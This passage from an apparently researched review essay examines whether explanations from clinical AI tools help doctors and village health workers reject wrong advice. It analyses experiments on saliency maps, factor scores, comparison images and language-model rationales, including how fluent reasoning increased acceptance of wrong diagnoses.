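Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A glucose level has a medical meaning that a single pixel lacks, so a clinician can consider whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. A clinician who sees that a worrying laboratory result barely affected the prediction has grounds to reject that prediction, and reporting such cases may help developers find a wider fault.

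This answers only part of the objection. A worker may know what a breathing rate of 52 means without knowing whether it should add 26 points to the girl's risk or 12. The worker can tell that a factor score is wrong only when it is plainly absurd, for instance if it showed fast breathing lowering the risk.

Some authors argue that a tool proven accurate doesn't need to give reasons, since doctors prescribe acetaminophen without fully understanding how it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) draws on 34 publications to set out this argument and the replies to it. One reply is that a drug's effects usually carry over from one hospital to another, but a model's accuracy may not. For example, an AI tool that had outperformed specialists at detecting eye disease during training could not grade many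 photographs in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that buyers can find such weaknesses by examining a tool's data and development, and that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. They are right about the Thai case, since no explanation can make up for a dark photograph. But their remedy works only if someone has tested the tool on similar patients in similar conditions, and Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative. Without a local test, the worker's own check may be the only safeguard.

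Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many advocates of explanations write as if clinicians would use AI and nothing else. This complaint applies less in a village, where the worker may have nothing else. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 publications and found that 27 argued that ethical use does not require explanations, at least in some contexts, while 17 argued that it does.

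### Verification: a cheaper way to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In its main example, a person must decide whether to believe a model's answer that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the model also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. People can then accept good answers quickly and spend their effort on the bad ones.

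Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the model, but someone still has to read the review to know whether the critic liked the film.

On this view, an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it describes the way the software reached its answer) matters little for a single decision. An inaccurate explanation of a "refer" recommendation is more useful than an accurate list of a thousand numerical weights if it directs the worker to a visible danger sign.

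Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published comparisons. They counted a success when person and model together did better than either alone.

| | Success | Unclear | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation lets people check the answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The fit may look closer than it is, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the studies' results were public. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, not decisions about patients. Their standard is also very strict. In the earlier example of 100 children, the discerning explanation raised the number of right decisions from 70 to 78, but it would fail by this standard because the model alone got 80 right.

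In the maze example, a drawn route that crosses a wall is certainly wrong, but there may be another way through. Checking the route can therefore confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out. Referral is similar. Under the WHO chart one danger sign is enough to refer, so a worker who confirms chest indrawing has confirmed the advice to refer. "Treat at home" is right only if every danger sign is absent, and the worker can confirm that only by looking for all of them. Explanations should therefore make it easy for workers to accept a correct referral, but will probably do much less to help them catch a missed one, which is the more dangerous mistake.

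An explanation might help if it covered every option, not only the recommended one. Fok and Weld consider a person who must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They predict, but did not test, that drawing the route to the recommended exit would not help, while drawing the shortest route to each exit would. The clinical equivalent would be a screen showing the evidence for and against both referral and home treatment, which would take longer to read.

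Even perfect checking leaves the worker to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. They get a model that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can check without error. Each accepts its right answers and solves the rest alone, so their scores are

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%.

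Similarly, a community health worker who correctly rejects a diagnosis of malaria may still not know what the child has. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two options, because rejecting one leaves the other.

### Effort: whether the check is worth making

An explanation that makes checking possible is no use if nobody checks. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking, mostly without being aware of it, against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this account, a worker checks if the check takes less time than

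The expected benefit of checking the AI's advice, measured in the worker's time, is the worker's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, multiplied by the time the worker would give to avoid the mistake.

For a minor illness, suppose the worker would give 40 minutes to avoid a mistake. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

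| | Believed chance advice is wrong | Chance check reveals it | Check is worth | Check takes | Worker checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone, full re-examination | 20% | 75% | 6 min | 10 min | No |
| Explanation points to one sign | 20% | 75% | 6 min | 1 min | Yes |
| Same, but worker can't judge the sign | 20% | 10% | 0.8 min | 1 min | No |
| Same as second row, but explanation also reassures the worker | 2% | 75% | 0.6 min | 1 min | No |

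An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still prevent it, if it leaves the worker too confident to bother.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose among four exits from a maze with help from a simulated model. In the first study, 170 people saw only the suggested exit and another 170 also saw the route. The model was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route went through a wall. People in a pilot had chosen correctly 83.5% of the time without help, so copying the model offered no advantage.

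The drawn route did not measurably change overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so people may use an explanation only when it saves them a great deal of effort.

In later studies by the same researchers, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to check than a line on the maze, so prose is not always the easiest explanation to use. In another study, with 114 people, paying participants more for correct answers reduced overreliance.

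These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI, but every wrong explanation in them contained a visible flaw. A medical model can give wrong advice based entirely on genuine findings, and then the worker has no such flaw to notice.

### Persuasion: reasons that make any advice more convincing

Explanations can also change people's decisions without people checking the advice. If the reasons match what people already think, they take them as confirmation. If not, Fok and Weld suggest, people often find it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the advice. Several of the studies they cite found that adding an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Explanations can also leave people with a false impression that they understand the model better, which the philosopher Boris Babic and his colleagues call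 "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, including judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions, so that simply persuading people to accept the model's answers would not look like better judgement. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and accuracy was no better than with the answers alone. Explanations written by humans had the same effect. Fok and Weld add that people working with the model did outperform either alone in these tasks, but that they also did so when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence, a figure much easier to produce than a paragraph of reasons.

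Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think before accepting a model's advice. Participants judged the nutritional content of meals, and some had to commit to an answer first or wait before the model's explanation appeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such designs reduced overreliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they least liked and trusted, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured less effective designs.

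Making workers more reluctant to switch to the model's answer can do harm when the model is right more often than they are. Among the 100 children, the worker and the model disagreed in 40 cases, and the model was right in 30 of them. A design that cut switching by ten percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong, would lose three correct decisions and save one. Asking workers to answer first makes sense if it helps them tell good advice from bad, or if the tool is not much better than they are. Otherwise the extra caution could do patients more harm than good.

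The 2024 experiment on explanation style suggested that showing similar past cases does not reliably reduce overreliance either. Results may vary because explanations expose a mistake only when people have relevant knowledge to compare them with, according to a theory by Chen and colleagues that Fok and Weld summarise. For a prostate scan, people need to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

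All 29 comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, and 18 used factor scores or highlighted words rather than the fluent prose of current language models. Two newer papers, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) and the review by Jackson and colleagues (2025), do not support the general assumption either.

If a tool is far more accurate than a village worker, an explanation that persuades the worker to follow it may prevent deaths. Fok and Weld consider it appropriate to follow a model that is more likely than the person to be right, even if it later turns out to have been wrong. But the worker is then no longer the independent check that the rules assume.

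### What changes in a village

Fok and Weld borrow an idea from research on group problem-solving. Someone with the right answer can persuade the others only if the group uses the same terms, has enough information to settle the question and knows enough to recognise the answer. That person also needs the ability, motivation and time to show that it is right. An AI tool and a village worker may not meet any of these conditions.

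Limited knowledge could make explanations either less useful or more useful. A worker who has never learned to recognise chest indrawing gains little from an explanation that mentions it. But explanations helped most in the hardest mazes, and referral decisions are harder for community health workers than for doctors, so explanations may help these workers more. They are most likely to help workers who would not have thought of a sign but can recognise it once they know where to look. "Watch her lower chest as she breathes in" should help these workers more than "+21 points". Everyone in the maze studies could recognise a wall, so the studies varied the difficulty of the task but not the knowledge needed to check the answer.

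Without a confirmatory test, the worker can check the reasons but not the answer. Suppose a tool suspects tuberculosis because an adult has coughed for three weeks and lost weight. The worker can confirm both symptoms, but other illnesses also cause them, and only a laboratory test could confirm tuberculosis. If the worker takes the symptoms as proof, the explanation will have made them overconfident even though it was accurate. The experiments indirectly support this prediction. Explanations failed in tasks such as predicting re-arrest, where nobody can look up the answer in advance, but those tasks also differ from mazes in other ways.

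When the queue is long, every minute spent checking keeps other patients waiting, so workers are less likely to check. The maze studies tested this reasoning by varying effort and payment, although an online participant's bonus is a poor substitute for a worker's concern for a child. The FDA warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they must act urgently. A short explanation that points to one sign should be more useful on a busy morning than a paragraph. But it may lead the worker to look at that sign and skip the rest of the examination. The maze studies could not have detected this because a maze has only one thing to check.

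Unrecorded facts are the hardest problem. If nobody lifts the girl's shirt and the worker enters "no danger signs", the tool will advise home treatment. Its explanation will accurately describe how the software reached that advice and will match the WHO chart, but it will be wrong about the girl. A warning about missing inputs, which the FDA recommends, would catch a blank box, but not a "no" entered without looking or a symptom the form doesn't include. Reminding the worker to look again might help, but software can do that without explaining its advice.

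The laboratory experiments could not test for this failure, because they put everything the participant needed on the screen.

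## Experiments with clinicians shown image highlights and factor scores

Clinicians' medical knowledge may help them notice a bad explanation that would fool other people. Nearly all the experiments that tested this with image highlights or factor scores recruited doctors from well-equipped hospitals.

### A biased model whose highlights showed the bias

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested whether saliency maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways)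 were to be the cause.

Two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. Six came with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a saliency map of the X-ray with each prediction.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (0.5 to 5.2) without the map and 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) with it. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5) without the map and 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) with it.

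The map therefore raised accuracy by about 1.5 points when the model was sound, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures. When the model was biased, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the map than without it, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

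One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps in such cases highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A clinician who recognized that low bone density is not evidence of pneumonia could have rejected the prediction.

Jabbour's explanation for the failure is that clinicians have to interpret the map. Here they had to notice that the colour lay on bone, guess that the model was responding to the bone's density, connect low density with old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. The map helped only with the first step. The clinicians also had the patient's history, laboratory results and X-ray, which could have led them to the right diagnosis without the map.

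The results give a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share q of patients gets biased predictions and clinicians see no maps, the average change in accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q, which falls to zero when q is about 20%. With maps, it falls to zero when q is about 33%. The maps' apparent advantage depends on the same two small differences, so it may not be real.

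### Accurate highlights and correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer benefit, but the study tested only correct advice. The 222 physicians in the analysis reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and some of the X-rays also had an annotation showing where the condition was visible. The annotation improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance, though the annotation seemed to help them more on the hardest case.

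The annotation may have shown the non-radiologists something they had overlooked, or may only have made them more willing to accept advice that was always right.

In another experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six of them and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

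When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with the box and 85.3% with the typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, they made the correct diagnosis in only 23.6% of cases with the box and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The box also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they checked it less.

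Six of the eight pieces of advice were right, so these figures give an average accuracy of 75.5% with the box and 70.5% with the typical X-ray. If the figures are taken at face value, the box would remain the better choice until three-quarters of the advice was wrong. The experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because no group saw the advice alone.

The box helped non-radiologists only when the tool reported high confidence in its advice, and it helped radiologists only when the tool reported low confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so the non-radiologists may have needed a precise box to see the abnormality.

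The best result for explained over unexplained advice comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, some with unexplained AI advice and others with explained advice. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3).

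Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from correctly clearing more healthy patients. The figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of healthy cases without explanations and 23% with them. In a rural screening programme, a similar effect would spare some families an unnecessary journey but would not increase the number of sick patients detected.

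Highlights may also reveal some kinds of error better than others. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of tools that judge how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let users check individual lesions, which helped them find errors in particular places but not faults in how the model had classified the cancer. Interviews do not measure how many errors people would catch in practice.

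### Highlights that name what the model found

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a tool that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the warning features dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. It shows clinicians the name of each feature it finds and outlines the feature on the image.

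Clinicians from many countries diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The difference between the last two could easily be chance among 116 participants. The model scored 81% on its own test images.

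The explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the tool by 18%, compared with the tool's diagnosis alone. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, reports a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. Chanda and colleagues' participants, however, trusted the tool just as much when it reported low certainty as when it reported high certainty.

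The explanation also raised agreement with the model by 2.4 percentage points, from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, from 63.0% to 67.9% (interval −1.2 to 10.9). If about a fifth of the advice was wrong, as the model's test score suggests, agreement with correct advice rose by only about two points. This pattern resembles that of the persuasive explanation in the hypothetical example of 100 children, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

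Clinicians who rarely examined moles with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, but they lost the most accuracy when they also saw its explanation. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most. The overall link between experience and benefit from the explanation was weak but plausible, because an expert can check a mole's edge for the "pseudopods" an explanation mentions, while a beginner has to trust the tool.

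### Factor scores for drug doses

Two of the main experiments on feature attributions with hospital doctors concern drug doses, for which there may be no single right answer.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the factors that had mattered most.

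The AI's advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what unaided doctors prescribed. With the list of factors, the shift was 85 ml. The doctors spent about as long on cases with the list (83 seconds) as on those without it (79 seconds), so they may have paid it little attention. Some said that the listed factors made no physiological sense.

The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues had no reference standard for the doses, so they could not tell whether the doctors had followed good or bad advice.

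Researchers can deal with this problem by including doses that experts judge to be unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit and prescribed for six patients. Doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with the experts' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a similar simulation with safe and unsafe advice and reports that physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials. That total combines both kinds of advice and does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the dose.

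*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports an experiment in which twenty physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be controlled, then answered again after seeing a model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They identified more of the patients whose disease was controlled but were slightly worse at identifying the others. Because the physicians saw the predictions and scores together, the predictions alone could have produced these changes.

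### The insulin experiment and its shuffled explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested the same advice with and without factor scores. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The tool's explanation screen lists ten items, such as recent blood glucose readings and earlier insulin doses. The researchers left at least a week between rounds and did not tell the clinicians that the cases were the same.

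Three specialists set the reference doses. The clinicians' doses differed from these by an average of 1.14 units when working alone, 1.01 units when shown the recommended dose and 0.89 units when also shown the explanation. The overall improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 after adding the explanation was not. The explanation always came last, so some of the improvement may also be due to practice.

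He and colleagues found that explained advice beat no advice and that plain advice did not, but this does not establish that explained advice beat plain advice. Their evidence therefore does not support their suggestion that explanations may sometimes be "indispensable for the model to work".

The original explanation method sometimes produced reasons that made no medical sense, so specialists and engineers added rules to prevent this. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after their lunchtime insulin was halved. The original explanation counted this as a reason to lower the next dose, while the revised one counted it as a reason to raise it. Specialists rated 52.5% of the items as fully correct before the rules were added and 74.3% afterwards.

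The rules changed the explanations but not the model that recommended the doses. If rising glucose really had led the model to recommend less insulin, the clinician needed to know that. The revised explanation would hide the fault and make the recommendation look sounder than it was.

In a further test with ten cases, the researchers kept the model's dose but replaced the explanation with nonsense by shuffling the factors and their scores. Specialists checked that none of the items was plausible, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit from the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, particularly among the junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians respond to the contents of an explanation and not only to its presence.

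However, the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy and confidence into one score, with nine possible combinations of changes in the two. The score could fall when a clinician kept a good dose but sensibly became less confident after reading nonsense. It can't distinguish this reaction from abandoning a good dose because of the nonsense, which would be a worse decision. Ten cases are also too few for firm conclusions.

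The experiment also did not test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because the researchers corrupted only the explanations. A wrong dose with a sensible explanation would be more dangerous.

### Comparison images in place of reasons

A tool can also help clinicians check its advice without explaining how it produced that advice. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians a suggested diagnosis beside four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. If the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the four, the physician has a reason to doubt the advice.

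In an online experiment, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with an optional saliency map, and the diagnosis with four comparison images. The AI was right for two-thirds of the X-rays.

When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the comparison images, 65% with the saliency map and 64% with the diagnosis alone. The intervals extend about 12 points either side, so these differences could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, physicians were correct 27%, 25% and 27% of the time, respectively.

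Across all cases, overall accuracy was about 55% with the comparison images, 52% with each of the other two AI formats, and 38% without AI. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the comparison images, but that figure matches only the two-thirds of cases in which the AI was right.

The researchers also suggest that clinicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because their accuracy in those cases was about the same as without AI. But physicians without AI were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed. The researchers did not record a first answer for each case, so they cannot say how often a physician abandoned a correct diagnosis.

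Among answers that physicians gave with low confidence, about 30% were right with comparison images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the saliency map. This is a reason to test comparison images further, but the groups were probably small. In the experiment with 220 physicians, when the advice was right, physicians did worse with a single typical X-ray than with a box. Those boxes came from radiologists, while Solomon and colleagues used maps calculated from a model, which may be less precise.

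The idea could suit village health workers better than a saliency map. For the girl with a cough, a phone could play short videos of children with and without chest indrawing, so the worker could compare them with the girl's breathing. This would help a worker who has heard of the sign but seldom seen it. None of these experiments tested anything similar.

### The effects side by side

The table shows the change in correct decisions, in percentage points unless otherwise stated. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Changes are relative to the same advice alone, except for the boxes, which the researchers compared with a typical X-ray.

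| Participants and task | Explanation | Effect when advice was right | Effect when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 US hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Saliency map | +1.5 (standard model) | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) (biased models) |
| 222 physicians, chest X-rays | Annotation on the image | +5.7 non-radiologists, +3.4 radiologists | Not tested |
| 220 US physicians, chest X-rays | Box on the image | +7.5 | −2.5, within chance |
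| 116 clinicians, melanoma | Named and outlined features | About +2 (rough estimate) | −4.8 (−10.9 to 1.2) |
| 69 physicians, chest X-rays | Saliency map | +1 | −2 |
| Same 69 physicians | Four comparison images | +5 | 0 |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | Explained AI advice | +4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) for right and wrong advice together | Not separated |
| 86 intensive care doctors, sepsis doses | List of important factors | No added influence on doses | No reference standard |
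| 8 clinicians, insulin doses | Factor scores | Average error 0.12 units smaller, not significant | Not tested |

The standard model in the first row also made mistakes sometimes, so its column heading is only approximately true. The melanoma cases had only two possible diagnoses, so each extra agreement with wrong advice was an extra wrong decision.

No experiment in the table shows that explanations clearly improved clinicians' decisions when the AI's advice was wrong. But participants saw few wrong answers, and several of the intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The better-supported gains were found when the advice was right, or when cases with right and wrong advice were counted together. The evidence is weakest for factor scores, because none of these experiments measured whether they help clinicians reject wrong advice. Yet of the explanations in this group, they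 are the one a clinic without imaging equipment could use most easily.

### From the hospital to a rural clinic

The evidence is mixed on how expertise affects the benefit of explanations. Annotations helped emergency physicians more than radiologists, and junior clinicians improved most in the insulin experiment. In the melanoma experiment, the least experienced did better without explanations. These results are compatible if explanations help people who can recognise a sign but might overlook it. A clinical officer with some X-ray practice may therefore gain from an accurate box on the image. A community health worker with no X-ray training would probably gain nothing from a highlighted patch.

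Less experienced workers may also be more likely to follow wrong advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines behaviour relevant to autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. But the reported percentages imply that the trained clinicians made only six of these decisions, four of them right, and the trainees only four. Everyone who used the tool saw the underlining and the suggestion together, so the experiment cannot show whether the underlining or the suggestion misled the trainees.

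The model's accuracy matters as much as the worker's. Persuading rural workers to follow a model that is more accurate than they are may help patients, but a model trained in city hospitals may have learned shortcuts that fail elsewhere. It might associate grainy images from old X-ray machines with tuberculosis because the clinics with such machines treated more patients who had it. The experiment on respiratory failure is the closest test of this danger. Highlighting the shortcut for trained hospital clinicians did not measurably restore their accuracy.

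The experiments counted each answer as final, with no colleague or later test to correct it. These conditions are closer to those of a clinical officer working alone than to normal hospital practice. But the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could check the model's advice against laboratory results and an X-ray, and biased advice still lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. A rural worker with only the patient's history and an examination has less evidence to check the advice against, and could lose more accuracy.

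## Experiments with clinicians shown written reasons

Rural clinics are more likely to get written rationales than saliency maps, because a language model can write reasons for almost any advice without a scan or an X-ray. A health worker can check a clinical sign named in the rationale against the patient, but fluent writing may also persuade a worker who doesn't check.

Many trials of language models can't separate these effects because they test the whole tool. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one such trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

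### Text, saliency maps and the two together

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues kept the AI's advice the same and changed only the explanation. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, shown with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

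Each participant saw 20 X-rays with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with a saliency map as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with both. The participants thought they were using four different AI models, but a single image-reading model made all the suggestions, and 70% of them were right. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they described the location and size of an abnormality in a radiologist's usual tone.

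Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right. They also rated how much of each explanation was correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two can differ, because an explanation may describe a real shadow accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues named the four possible combinations:

| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Convincing | Pneumonia, with highly rated reasons |
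| Right | Less correct | Confusing | Inhaled food or fluid, with poorly rated reasons |
| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | Bleeding in the lung, with highly rated reasons |
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | Partial lung collapse, with poorly rated reasons |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (no explanation, text, saliency maps, or both text and maps). When the AI's advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with saliency maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with both. They were also 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice when they read the AI's reasons than when they saw no explanation.

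Text also made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice when doing so helped them. In the confusing cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with text and maps together. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions. The persuasive explanation in the example of 100 children worked the same way.

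The combination of text and map did best in the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. The paper reports the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. In the confusing and misleading cases, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a result of borderline significance. The combination may have helped because readers could check the text against the map. If the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, a reader can see that something is wrong.

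Kayser and colleagues' conclusion that text causes "severe overreliance" is too strong. Across all the wrong advice, text differed significantly from the other kinds of explanation, but not from no explanation. The 10.1-point effect comes from only some of the wrong advice, and each participant saw about six wrong suggestions per condition. Still, the participants' opinions would not have revealed the problem. They gave text the best average ranking, and they thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

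### Step-by-step reasoning against a short answer

The text in that experiment was a sentence or two from a small specialised model. A general language model can also write out its reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 randomised experiment that compared a chain of thought with a shorter answer.

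The researchers recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each read 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz and typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer of about 63 words with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning of about 189 words, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each.

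Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). This is the most favourable result for written reasons among these experiments.

However, asking GPT-4 for steps changed its advice as well as its explanation. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out steps and in 15 when it gave a short answer. One more right answer in 20 could raise a radiologist's accuracy by as much as five percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore also analysed only the cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were equally right or wrong in every group. Radiologists' accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the steps and 89.6% with the short answer, and the analysis found no significant effect of the steps. However, dropping the other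 cases made a real effect harder to detect, and a statistical adjustment that used all the cases still favoured the steps. The experiment suggests that the reasoning may have helped, but it does not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the better advice.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the steps helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. Their own figures give little support for this:

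| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Radiologists agreed, short answer | Radiologists agreed, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning steps agreed with its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who did not. They agreed with right diagnoses at least as often when the steps contained errors as when the steps were sound. If they had been checking the steps, the errors should have made some of them hesitate. These are only rates of agreement, though, and some radiologists would have reached the same diagnosis without the AI.

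The list of five diagnoses did worse, and radiologists agreed with its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. The list ranked the options and gave reasons for the first one, whereas Fok and Weld had predicted that people would choose better if they saw the case for every option. Spitzer and colleagues also suspect that naming five diagnoses discouraged radiologists from considering others.

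### Better reasons make wrong advice more convincing

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment led from Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. When the model's rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If a reader otherwise made each error 30% of the time, the first rate would fall to 25% and the second would rise to 42%.

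In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump on the front of her chest. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and described the scan in persuasive detail. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A diagnosis that nearly fits the patient is easier to defend, so readers may have accepted this one because of the near fit rather than the rationale.

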